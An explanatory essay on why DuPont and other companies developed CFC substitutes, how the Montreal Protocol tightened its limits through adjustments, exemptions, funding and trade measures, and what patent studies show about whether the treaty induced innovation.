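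Sources also disagree about when DuPont stopped, which affects the explanation of why it did. The German trade magazine Die Kälte, whose history of refrigerants relies heavily on DuPont staff, says the company ended the work in 1980 because customers weren't interested. Greenpeace says the work ended after Reagan took office in January 1981, when DuPont knew that no political pressure was coming. Maxwell and Briscoe also mention the Academy's reassuring reports, which would put the end later still. If DuPont stopped in 1980, the political explanation looks weak, because the EPA was threatening that year to ban the rest of its CFC business.

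The market explanation fits any of these dates. Richard Heckert, a later chairman of DuPont, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." In September 1986, DuPont said that its research, published in 1980, had found several environmentally acceptable compounds that suited some uses. These were identified substitutes, in the terms used earlier, but nobody would pay to develop them because neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to commercialise them.

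CFCs earned too little to justify much research. Their patents had expired in the 1940s, so any competent chemical company could make them. After the aerosol ban the industry had too many plants, and for more than a decade producers could not raise prices faster than inflation. By Smith's figures, DuPont's CFC business earned 1.6% of sales after tax in the late 1970s and 3% in the early 1980s. On sales of $600 million, roughly what DuPont sold in the late 1980s, 3% comes to $18 million a year. Producing the substitutes commercially would take investments of hundreds of millions of dollars. DuPont chose instead to cut costs and become the lowest-cost American producer of CFCs.

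### What the higher price meant to buyers

Estimates of the price gap varied widely. A plastics trade paper quoted in the court transcript McSpotlight's *Day 011* (1994) had put the cost of substitutes at up to three times that of CFC-11. The EPA expected three to five times, and Maxwell and Briscoe give five to ten times. The estimates probably differ partly because the forecasters had different compounds in mind, since HCFC-22 was already in mass production and HFC-134a was not.

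The table below shows how little the higher price would have added to the cost of a finished machine. It assumes a $12,000 car whose air conditioner holds 1 kg of refrigerant, and a $600 refrigerator with 0.2 kg of refrigerant in its pipes and 1 kg of CFC-11 in its insulating foam. These are round numbers for illustration. CFCs cost $1.50 a kilogram, and a kilogram of substitute replaces a kilogram of CFC.

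| | Car | Refrigerator, cooling gas only | Refrigerator, gas and foam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical cost with CFCs | $1.50 (0.01% of price) | $0.30 (0.05%) | $1.80 (0.3%) |
| Substitute at 3 times the price | $4.50 (0.04%) | $0.90 (0.15%) | $5.40 (0.9%) |
| Substitute at 10 times the price | $15.00 (0.13%) | $3.00 (0.5%) | $18.00 (3%) |

A car buyer would never notice an extra $13.50. The refrigerator buyer might notice $16.20, though it is still under 3% of the price.

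By the highest estimate, a company making a million refrigerators a year would pay about $16 million a year more than its competitors if it alone switched to a substitute, and its refrigerators would keep food no colder. It would also have to redesign the compressor. No company had a reason to go first. If a rule covered every manufacturer, their costs would rise together and they could pass them on to customers.

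A limit on production would also narrow the price gap by making CFCs scarcer and more expensive. Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, predicted that the EPA's rules for carrying out the treaty would double the price of CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. A substitute at three times the old CFC price would then cost only 50% more than CFCs.

The table leaves out the cost that worried users most. They had billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on CFCs, and a sudden end to supplies would have made it useless before it wore out. Maxwell and Briscoe report that industry mainly wanted the change to coincide with the normal introduction of new models.

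### The shift of 1986

By June 1986, growth in other uses of CFCs had more than offset the lost aerosol sales. That month two DuPont scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, began to work out how rising CFC production would affect ozone. In almost every scenario they tried, continued growth led to significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should rise no further, and senior management agreed.

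The Alliance announced in September that it would support limits on the growth of CFCs. DuPont waited for that announcement, then called for an international protocol to limit emissions and said that substitutes could be on sale in volume in roughly five years if the incentives were there. The American users and producers in the Alliance moved together, while European producers held out, so Falkner's claim that DuPont single-handedly broke the industry's united front is true only of the international industry.

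DuPont gave scientific reasons for its decision. It pointed to the return of production to mid-1970s levels and to models that all predicted serious ozone depletion if emissions grew to three to five times the current level. It did not rely on the Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists had reported sixteen months earlier, and it maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. The internal study came before the announcement, which is decent evidence that DuPont's concern was genuine. But the science it cited supported only a cap, and does not explain why DuPont was also preparing to sell substitutes.

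Maxwell and Briscoe think profit explains it. Once governments capped production, customers in growing markets would need an alternative, and few companies could make one. DuPont could then sell a smaller quantity of a specialty chemical at a much higher margin. For example, selling a third of the old tonnage at five times the price would raise revenue by two thirds. Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC division, later said of the coming regulation that "there is a tremendous market potential."

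DuPont seems to have been more cautious than this account implies. Smith finds that it resumed research in the mid-1980s with only $5 million, and that until 1988 its CFC business spent less than half the company average on research as a share of sales. DuPont may have been waiting for a treaty to guarantee the market. But Anthony Vogelsberg, its environmental manager for these products at the time, told Die Kälte that there was even talk of leaving the business, which made up less than 3% of company sales. By his account, leaving would have made commercial sense, and management stayed in for ethical reasons. His recollection flatters DuPont and appeared in a friendly magazine, but it is some evidence that the profits did not look certain at the time.

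DuPont also had good reason to fear stricter American rules. EPA officials said in 1986 that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and Fay believed that strict domestic regulation was coming unless industry acted first. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes Richard Barnett of the Alliance, who wrote in the *New York Times* that November that industry would support international action but "resist premature, unilateral action". In its statement, DuPont asked the EPA to settle future rules through a committee that included producers and users. In the treaty talks, the company wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. DuPont accepted the treaty's 50% cut as better than what Washington might do alone, provided that European producers gained no advantage.

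Patent expiry is a popular explanation, but it cannot explain why DuPont changed its mind in 1986, because CFCs had been off patent for forty years. Company officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part. Mostafa Tolba, who had overseen the treaty talks as head of the UN Environment Programme, said in 1990 that industry backed the protocol because patents no longer protected CFCs, so every company had an equal chance to sell new and more profitable compounds. The lack of patents does help to explain why CFCs earned so little. DuPont also disputed the ozone theory for a decade, and for part of that time it had no research programme on HFCs, which is evidence against some sceptics' claim that producers invented the theory to sell them.

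European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, but little evidence that emerged later supports this. In March 1988, HFC-134a still needed years of safety tests. DuPont had also offered its rivals the results of its earlier research, including eight compounds it thought most promising. ICI opened its own plant in the same year as DuPont.

Fear of American rules fits the timing best and also explains why DuPont asked for a treaty rather than just a delay. The hope of profit helps explain why DuPont moved before the European producers, who had lost less in the 1970s and still had a large aerosol market to protect. Maxwell and Briscoe call this a coalition of "the green and the greedy". Environmental groups wanted less CFC in the air, DuPont wanted a market for its research and equal rules for its competitors, and both could support the same treaty. Such a coalition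 depends on some companies expecting to gain more than others from a rule.

### The phase-out announcement of March 1988

The treaty required only a 50% cut. In February 1988 three US senators wrote to remind DuPont of its old pledge. Heckert replied for DuPont on 4 March that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions."

On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere, by as much as 6% in winter. Earlier models had predicted such losses only in the distant future. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont end CFC production, senior management agreed within a week, and on 24 March the company announced that it aimed to phase out CFCs.

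DuPont's commercial prospects were much the same on 24 March as on 4 March, so the panel's report must explain the timing of the company's decision, though it explains less about the decision itself. Falkner points out that the report did not dictate any policy, and that DuPont could have kept defending the 50% cut, as most CFC users did. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already settled on substitutes in 1986 and was now only speeding up. Its managers knew that the report would lead to tighter rules, and the vice-president for external affairs warned colleagues that a rival would announce first and take the credit. One executive, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects that week. He may well have been right, since DuPont had already studied those effects two years earlier.

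The announcement gave no date for ending production. Multinational Monitor (1990), reviewing Sharon Roan's book *Ozone Crisis*, called it mostly a public relations ploy, because DuPont had promised to stop only when alternatives were available. DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, and said it was doing so at the US government's request. But it had also increased its spending on substitutes, committing over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, by Falkner's figures. By 1993 it said it had invested more than $500 million. Frieherr's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* described a once-quiet research field that had become "a very hot race" after the treaty and DuPont's decision.

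Smith reports that DuPont's partners in the Alliance felt betrayed, and users worried about how they would service the equipment they already owned.

### How users upset the plan

DuPont expected to sell less of the new chemicals than it had sold of CFCs. It assumed that foreign aerosol makers would switch to other propellants, that some foam makers would stop using fluorocarbons, and that recycling would supply much of the gas for old equipment. It did not expect to lose the electronics industry, which replaced CFC-113 with water-based cleaning and no-clean soldering while DuPont was still looking for a similar solvent. An environmental manager at one electronics company told Maxwell and Briscoe, "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace." CFC-113 had been the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. World consumption of CFC-113 fell by more than half between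 1988 and 1992.

European producers had similar disappointments. They first offered HCFC-22 to the aerosol industry, which could have adopted it with only small changes to its factories. Then Johnson Wax and a few others began advertising sprays as "ozone friendly", and the rest of the industry switched to hydrocarbons. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt refrigerator maker, to build ten machines cooled by hydrocarbons in 1992. By 1996 hydrocarbons had 90% of the German market for household refrigerators, which badly hurt the chemical company Hoechst's plans for HFC-134a.

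The plan worked best in American refrigerators and large commercial cooling systems. Falkner attributes this partly to close ties between refrigeration companies and their chemical suppliers, and partly to American safety rules that kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out. Electronics companies had weaker ties to the chemical industry and were used to changing their processes quickly.

DuPont also lost some of its allies among environmental groups, which wanted HCFCs banned. The company had planned to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs, and it warned Congress that even the possibility of regulating them would discourage investment in substitutes. In 1990 Congress limited HCFCs anyway and set an eventual end to HCFC-22. It also taxed CFCs, which took some of the extra profit producers could have made as supplies tightened. By then DuPont had invested so much in replacing CFCs that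 it had little reason to protect them. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to bring the American phase-out forward, and President George H. W. Bush later moved the deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995.

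## How the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits

The Montreal Protocol that DuPont accepted in 1987 required industrial countries only to halve their consumption of five CFCs by 1998. By the end of 1992, they had agreed to end it completely in 1996. They could move this fast because the treaty let the countries that had ratified it change the percentages and dates by a vote at their regular meetings.

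### The schedule

Each limit is a percentage of what a country produced and consumed in 1986. The original text, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then lowered the limit to 80% from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Secondary accounts give different years for the 50% cut, probably because its first twelve months ran from 1 July 1998 to 30 June 1999. The 50% cut would take effect unless two thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for two thirds of all the parties' consumption, decided otherwise.

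In June 1990 the parties agreed in London to end CFC consumption in 2000, with interim limits of 50% from 1995 and 15% from 1997 (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting*, 1990). In Copenhagen in November 1992 they moved the end date to 1 January 1996 and set a limit of 25% for the two years before it (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting*, 1992).

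| Year | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–92 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1993 | 100%, then 80% from July | 100% | 100% |
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1998 | 80%, then 50% from July | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The London schedule was looser than the original for 1994 because its new steps replaced the 80% limit due in 1993. Copenhagen then tightened the 1994 limit. The columns for 1993 to 1999 add up to 5.25 times an industrial country's 1986 consumption under the original schedule, 3.45 times under London and 1.5 times under Copenhagen.

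### What the limits counted

Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country without a CFC factory still had a limit on what it could buy. The limit applied to a country's total in ODP-tonnes, not to each CFC separately.

Suppose an industrial country consumed 60,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986. The treaty gives CFC-113 an ODP of 0.8, so the baseline is 60,000 + 40,000 = 100,000 ODP-tonnes, and a 50% limit allows 50,000. If the country's electronics factories stop using CFC-113, they remove 40,000 ODP-tonnes, and users of CFC-12 have to give up only 10,000 tonnes, a sixth of what they used. Governments therefore did not need to predict which industry would find a substitute first. Halons had a separate limit, so a country could not cut CFCs and keep releasing halons instead.

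The production limits were looser than they look, because producers could exceed them by 10% of their 1986 output, rising to 15% at the last step, to supply developing countries. A country that made 100,000 ODP-tonnes in 1986 could still make 15,000 a year after its own consumption had to reach zero. The consolidated text of the *Montreal Protocol* also excludes from "production" both feedstock, meaning controlled chemicals used up in making other chemicals, and recycled gas. The exclusion of recycled gas let owners of old refrigerators and car air conditioners keep refilling them legally.

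### Adjustments without new ratification

An ordinary amendment to a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. The Montreal negotiators kept amendments for bringing new chemicals under control, but created a faster procedure, called an adjustment, for chemicals already on the list. The parties first try for consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can pass an adjustment, if they account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the listed chemicals. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN circulates the decision.

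The London meeting used both procedures, and the adjustments took effect sooner than the amendment. The new CFC limits entered into force on 7 March 1991, about eight months after the meeting (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1991). The London Amendment, which added more CFCs and two other chlorinated chemicals, entered into force on 10 August 1992, more than two years after the meeting (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993). Even then it bound only the parties that had ratified it, which numbered 65 by the end of July 1993, according to a United Nations handbook. The Copenhagen adjustments, by contrast, bound every party from that September, three months before the 25% limit began. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added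 HFCs, also needed ratification.

Governments that joined agreed in advance that a majority could impose stricter limits on them. They had some protection, because large consumer countries acting together could block a vote and any country could withdraw after four years. But a government could no longer escape a stricter limit by failing to ratify it, which removed the usual incentive to delay.

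### Expert panels

The 1987 text required the parties to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from panels of experts. Technical committees each covered a particular use, such as refrigeration, aerosols or solvents. According to PlenaMata, most of the people testing replacements were engineers at companies that made or used CFCs. The committees that reviewed their results included regulators, independent researchers and engineers from other companies. The committees reported how far and how fast each use could change, and governments then set the limits.

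Companies had a reason to tell a committee that change was impossible. But CFC users did not share the producers' interests, and a company that had already switched could contradict one that claimed it couldn't. For example, an electronics firm that had adopted no-clean soldering had nothing to gain from defending a rival's use of CFC-113. Such checks work less well when no company in an industry has switched, or when every company that understands a process wants to keep it.

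### An exemption from request to expiry

At London, the parties had allowed exemptions only for halons, in uses "for which no adequate alternatives are available." At Copenhagen, they extended exemptions to CFCs for any use they agreed was essential, in the same paragraph that brought the end date forward. Without that clause, governments with no replacement for some medical product would have had a strong reason to oppose the earlier date for all other uses.

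HFC-134a was already in production, but nobody had a finished and approved inhaler that used it for albuterol, the most common asthma drug. A government that wanted CFCs for inhalers after 1995 had to nominate the use and state how many tonnes it needed for a given year. Under the test the parties adopted at Copenhagen, the use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and have no feasible and acceptable alternative. Recycled or stockpiled CFCs also had to be unable to meet the need. The technical panel reviewed the nominations, and the parties approved quantities. In 1994 they approved the first quantities for inhalers, to begin in 1996.

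The first CFC-free albuterol inhaler reached American patients in 1996, the year the phase-out took effect, but one product could not supply the whole country. The exemption continued while other companies developed their own and built factories. In 2003 the parties decided that industrial countries would get no more CFCs for inhalers unless they submitted a plan to stop using them in albuterol inhalers. In 2005 American regulators set an end date, and CFC albuterol inhalers left the market at the end of 2008, thirteen years after the general phase-out.

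The exemption for CFC inhalers lasted thirteen years, although the tonnages were tiny compared with 1986 sales. It ended because it covered a use for a stated period and gave no company a lasting right to CFCs. Companies that had paid to develop new inhalers also wanted CFC inhalers off the market, since cheap generic versions competed with theirs. For halons, by contrast, the parties decided in 1993 that no country needed new production for essential uses in 1994, because recycled stocks would be enough.

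### Developing countries and the Multilateral Fund

Industrial countries had used most of the CFCs, and poorer countries were only beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers. The 1987 treaty let a developing country delay each limit by ten years as long as its CFC consumption stayed below 0.3 kg per person.

That allowance was large enough to undo the treaty. China and India had about 1.9 billion people between them. At 0.3 kg each, they could have consumed 570,000 tonnes a year, close to 60% of what the whole world bought in 1986. Neither country had joined by late 1989, so no limit applied to them.

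The London meeting offered developing countries money through the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of complying with the treaty, and split the bill according to the scale that sets their UN dues. An incremental cost is the extra cost of avoiding the controlled chemical. If a foam maker needs a new machine anyway, and the CFC-free model costs $500,000 while the ordinary one costs $350,000, the incremental cost is $150,000. Donors and recipients have to agree on the figure. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

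Contributions to the Fund had passed $2.5 billion by 2009, according to the economist Scott Barrett's Policy Exchange pamphlet *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009). That is not much for changing technology in most of the world's countries. The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni, in *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation*, values CFC production in 1987 at $2.2 billion. Before inflation, nearly two decades of contributions were therefore about equal to the value of one year's CFC production.

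Developing countries kept a later end date than the one set in Copenhagen. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* notes that their phase-out finished in 2010, ten years after the date set in London.

### Trade measures

Money made joining cheaper, but a country could still hope to gain by staying out. If others gave up CFCs, it would enjoy the same recovery of the ozone layer without paying for it, which economists call free riding. It could also attract CFC factories and sell cheap CFC refrigerators to countries that had stopped making them, a problem known as leakage.

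The treaty's trade measures closed off those gains in stages:

- **CFCs and halons:** parties had to ban imports from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, which was on 1 January 1989.
- **Exports:** from 1993, CFCs that a country sold to non-parties still counted as its own consumption, so such sales used up its quota. Developing countries in the treaty could not export to non-parties at all.
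- **Products containing CFCs**, such as refrigerators: the parties had three years to draw up a list, and then had to ban imports of the listed products from non-parties.
- **Products made with CFCs but not containing them**, such as circuit boards: the parties had five years to decide whether a ban was feasible. Experts advised that it was not, and the parties never adopted one. A board washed in CFC-113 looks much like one washed in water.

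A country outside the treaty could avoid the import bans by showing that it met the limits. The measures therefore pressured countries to stop using CFCs, whether or not they signed.

Barrett argues that these measures changed the problem governments faced. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) illustrates this with a numerical example of five identical countries. A country that keeps its CFCs gains 5 points for itself. A country that gives them up provides 2 points to each of the five, including itself. Free trade between two countries is worth 3 points to each. Under the trade measures, members trade freely only with other members, and non-members only with other non-members. The table shows what one country receives, depending on how many of the other four join.

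| Other countries that join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade measures: join | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| No trade measures: stay out | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Trade measures: join | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Trade measures: stay out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Without trade measures, a country scores 3 points more by staying out, whatever the others do. So all five countries stay out and score 17 each, although they would score 22 each if they all joined.

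With trade measures, whether a country does better by joining depends on how many others have joined. If two have, it scores 15 points by staying out and 12 by joining, so it stays out. If three have, it scores 14 by staying out and 17 by joining, so it joins, and then the last country does too. Once every country has joined, leaving would cut a country's score from 22 to 13, so nobody has to police the agreement.

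Joining is riskiest at the start, because a country that joins alone falls from 17 points to 2. A treaty can remove that risk by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from countries with at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, so a government that ratified early took on no obligations until its main trading partners had also ratified.

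Barrett and Dannenberg had students in Germany play this game for money, in groups of five. When any one player could impose the trade rule on the whole group, 19 of 20 groups tried it, and four of those failed to get enough players to cooperate. The researchers then made trade worth only 1 point per partner, so a player gained from joining only if all four others joined. All 20 groups tried the rule, and fewer than half succeeded. Under a procedure modelled on a treaty, the rule took effect only if four players voted for it, and those players then had to cooperate. Three quarters of the groups adopted the rule and succeeded. The experiment is good evidence that the entry threshold matters. It doesn't show whether real governments faced payoffs like these, because the researchers chose numbers for which a trade rule could work.

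Actual ratifications give more direct evidence. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) used the dates when countries ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate whether one country's joining sped up or slowed down others. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, the result shows that early joiners caused others to join, because of the trade restrictions. That effect is hard to isolate from dates alone, since the science and the substitutes were improving over the same years and would have led countries to join anyway.

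A threat to stop trading works only if others believe it, and trade bans usually also hurt the country that imposes them. Barrett thinks the Montreal threat was credible because the parties feared leakage, which gave them their own reason to keep out non-parties' products. No party ever had to carry out the threat. That is consistent with his theory, but also with most countries joining regardless. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the benefits of acting exceeded the costs for most countries, and that some influential ones had reason to act even alone. For the United States, staying out was probably never as attractive as the table suggests. The trade measures must have mattered more to smaller and poorer countries, which stood to lose access to large markets.

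Barrett does not think the method transfers easily, because trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a broad climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. Restrictions on CFCs were easier to enforce because customs officers only had to look for a few chemicals and the products that contained them.

### Joint problem-solving by sector

In *Fixing the Climate*, the legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist David Victor give most of the credit to the committees. They call the method experimentalist governance. Governments set a broad goal that they expect to revise, the people closest to each technology try out solutions, and their peers compare the results and spread what works. *Fixing the Climate with Experimentalist Governance* (Annicchiarico, Baratta and colleagues, 2023), a debate about the book to which Sabel contributed, explains that he and Victor want climate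 policy to copy this model because they believe the Paris Agreement has failed.

On this account, the exemptions were part of the search for substitutes. A company that wanted to keep using CFCs had to justify this to engineers who might already have solved the same problem. If they had, the company lost its case for an exemption and learned of the solution.

Battistoni objects that the real story is that the big CFC producers could earn more from newer chemicals, which Sabel and Victor mention only in a parenthesis. This criticism is fair for refrigerators, since DuPont and ICI developed HFC-134a in competition with each other and no committee designed it for them. The criticism doesn't fit solvents well, because the electronics industry's replacements for CFC-113 earned the producers nothing.

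Barrett's theory explains why countries joined the protocol and stayed in it, but not why they tightened its limits. The trade measures changed little between 1987 and 1992, yet over that period industrial countries cut the consumption they would allow themselves from 1993 to 1999 by about 70%. Trade measures could reassure a government that its competitors would face the same stricter limits, but not that hospitals and electronics factories would cope. The committees could assess that, and by 1992 they had several years of results from companies that had already switched. New evidence of ozone loss gave governments a reason to act on those results.

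Sabel and Victor probably have the better explanation of how fast the limits tightened in industrial countries, although crediting the committees with most of the tightening goes too far. Companies sent engineers to the committees because a deadline was coming, and they took the deadline seriously because it also bound their foreign competitors. The account also explains little about China and India, which had few companies on the early committees. Both countries joined the protocol within two years of the offer of money, when they were about to lose export markets by staying out.

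## Whether the substitutes or the treaty came first

Scholars disagree about why companies developed the substitutes that the treaty's committees reported on. If substitutes were ready before 1987 and made agreement easy, governments facing a different hazard should expect a treaty only after someone has invented a replacement. If the treaty's limits led companies to develop the substitutes, governments that put off limits until a replacement exists could wait indefinitely.

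### The two positions

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains the treaty by American self-interest. He argues that the protocol's benefits to the United States far exceeded its costs, so the country would have gained by making the required cuts even if no other country had. He therefore denies that the ozone negotiations were a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate although all would gain if everyone cooperated. In a passage that Dugoua quotes, he adds that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives." Dugoua lists the economist Geoffrey Heal among those who take a similar view.

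Economic theory seemed to support them. A 1994 model by Scott Barrett predicts that many countries will join an environmental treaty only when cutting pollution is cheap. In that case, most would have made the cuts anyway, so the treaty adds little. An economist who accepts the model can infer from Montreal's success that replacing CFCs must have been cheap.

Benedick, the American negotiator, credited the treaty for the substitutes, but Dugoua notes that he cited only articles from the *New York Times* and a chemical trade magazine. She finds firmer support in Edward Parson's 2003 history of the ozone negotiations, which attributes the end of the producers' early research to cost and the lack of new rules. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann called the story that substitutes were already available the most widespread myth about the protocol.

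Sunstein cites Parson's book too, as evidence that American companies led the development of substitutes. The two sides disagree more about when and why companies acted than about what they did. Sunstein could be right that the treaty served American interests even if he is wrong that the transition was already under way. If the benefits exceeded the costs by as much as he thinks, the treaty was well worth it for the United States even with substitutes at five times the price of CFCs.

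### Counting inventions

When companies respond to a rule by looking for a cheaper way to comply, economists call this induced innovation. The idea goes back to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. A treaty can have the same effect before any cuts are required, as long as companies believe that governments will enforce it.

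Dugoua's 2025 study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* was the first to measure whether the Montreal Protocol had this effect. She began with 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from the AFEAS review of substitutes, and the other two from Benedick's and Parson's books. Companies were already producing only two of them, HCFC-22 on a large scale and HCFC-142b on a small one.

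She then searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for the names of these molecules, including their synonyms, since HCFC-22 alone has 39 other names. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mention at least one substitute. American companies and inventors held about 60% of the patents, Europeans 25% and the Japanese 12%.

Both counts were low and almost flat before 1987, then climbed steeply. Patents mentioning HFC-134a rose from about one a year to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. Across all 14 molecules, the average number of patents a year rose by about 550%. Of the 566 firms that filed patents on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, but the other 13% filed 57% of the patents.

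Even a rise this large could have little to do with the treaty, because companies might have been patenting more chemicals of every kind.

### Two ways to estimate what the treaty added

For comparison, Dugoua used chemicals that American law has classed as hazardous air pollutants since 1990, such as benzene and formaldehyde. Many of them are used in the same industries as the CFC substitutes. They have no connection with the ozone layer, so the treaty should not have affected research on them. She left out three that companies had proposed as replacements for CFCs.

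Her first method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. The numbers below are invented but produce her actual estimate for patents.

| Patents a year per molecule | Before the treaty | After the treaty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CFC substitute | 5 | 28 | +23 |
| Average air pollutant | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Effect of the treaty | | | 23 − 2 = 21 |

Subtracting one from the other removes anything that raised patenting on both groups, such as a general boom in chemistry. The method assumes that without the treaty the substitutes would have followed the same path as the pollutants. To make this plausible, Dugoua chose the 28 pollutants whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes. Because the pollutants were chosen to match, the similarity before 1987 is not independent evidence that the two groups would have stayed similar afterwards without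 the treaty.

In her real data, each substitute gained about 21 patents a year from 1988 to 1992, a rise of nearly 400% over the earlier average of 5.4. Articles rose by more than 500%, from about 2 a year per molecule to about 15, after she subtracted the change for the pollutants. The effect became statistically clear in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles.

The first method counts many patents more than once. More than a third of them mention several substitutes, so it treats 3,270 patents as 5,999. In her second method, synthetic control, Dugoua counted each patent once and treated the 14 molecules as a single chemical. No real pollutant had a similar patent record, so she built an artificial one from a weighted average of 30 pollutants, setting the weights so that it tracked the combined substitutes up to 1985. The estimated effect is the gap that opened between the two afterward.

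By this method, the treaty added 84 patents a year from 1988 to 1992, a rise of about 135%, and 49 articles a year up to 1995, a rise of about 180%. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, Dugoua repeated the exercise for each pollutant as if the treaty had applied to it. Most of these placebo tests gave a smaller gap than the real test did.

One estimate of the increase in patents is 21 a year for each of 14 molecules, or 294 a year in total, while the other is 84 a year. Each patent mentions 1.8 substitutes on average, so removing the double counting reduces 294 to about 160, which is still nearly twice 84. The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of comparison chemicals. The lower estimate is safer, and it still means that patenting more than doubled.

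The 135% rise in patents also fits earlier evidence on how invention responds to prices. A 1983 study predicted that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000%. By Dugoua's calculation, the rise in patents would then mean 0.14 to 0.27% more patents for each 1% increase in price. An earlier study of energy-saving inventions found an increase of 0.06 to 0.35%.

### Hidden inventions, consumer pressure and public money

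Patent dates help test the European suspicion that DuPont had kept a breakthrough secret. Dugoua argues that companies holding back inventions would have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market, before competitors could. Monthly patent counts instead rose gradually in the two years after September 1987, with no early spike. Secrecy was also difficult because chemical companies had to test new solvents and refrigerants with customers.

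DuPont and its American competitor Allied did apply, within weeks of the signing, for a few patents that later inventors cited heavily. Dugoua takes this as a sign that the two had a head start on some technologies. But DuPont's 1980 patent had already made its early work on HFC-134a public, and most patents from both companies came after 1989. The absence of a spike in patents doesn't rule out unpatented knowledge of how to run a plant, but that knowledge would have been of little use without the toxicity tests, which had not yet started.

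Consumer pressure is harder to dismiss, because photographs and maps of the ozone hole had made CFCs notorious. Dugoua reviewed 1,001 applications to the EPA to use a particular substitute for a particular purpose. She identified six molecules that ordinary buyers would never encounter, because companies used them in large cooling plants, precision cleaning and similar settings. Patents on almost all of these also rose sharply after 1987. Patents on molecules in consumer products rose more, but the difference disappeared once she controlled for the subjects the patents covered.

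The test rules out shoppers as the main cause, but campaigners also pressured industrial companies directly. According to Andersen and colleagues, an American environmental group used EPA data in 1987 to shame the country's largest CFC emitters, among them AT&T, IBM and the US Air Force. Greenpeace had campaigned at Hoechst and DuPont plants the year before. Companies could therefore be embarrassed for using solvents that consumers never saw. But public anger over spray cans in the 1970s led to almost no patents on the 14 molecules, so bad publicity alone was probably not enough.

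Government research grants could also have raised the number of patents. Governments did pay for some research on CFC substitutes, although Dugoua writes that she knows of no programme ever set up to do so. According to Shedlick and colleagues, NIST started studying refrigerants in 1982 and established a formal programme in 1987, partly funded by other organisations, including the US Department of Energy and the EPA. The Japanese government also searched for new fluorinated compounds.

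Still, the omission hardly affects her result. NIST's programme cost $68,000 in 1987 and $75,000 in 1988, while DuPont alone committed more than $30 million in 1988. Companies filed about 96% of the patents. NIST's staff published more than 140 articles and papers on refrigerants between 1986 and 1996, and these could make up at most about 7% of the articles in her count. NIST set up the programme after governments signed the protocol, so some of this public research was a response to the treaty.

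### What the patent counts leave out

Some of the patents in Dugoua's count may mention a substitute only in passing, but the rise remained when she gave more weight to patents that named the molecules often or that later patents cited. Even so, the count measures research activity, and many patents never become products. It doesn't show how much cheaper or better the substitutes became.

The patent count also covers only 14 molecules. Hydrocarbon sprays, water-based cleaning, no-clean soldering and recycling machines replaced a large share of CFC use, and a patent on any of them is counted only if it mentions one of the 14. The treaty may have prompted just as much invention in those methods, but the count can't measure it.

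A more serious difficulty is that the discovery of the ozone hole, the threat of drastic American rules, the treaty and the proof that CFCs were to blame all came between 1985 and 1988. Comparing the substitutes with benzene controls for a general boom in chemistry, but not for news about ozone, which gave companies a reason to work on CFC substitutes but not on benzene.

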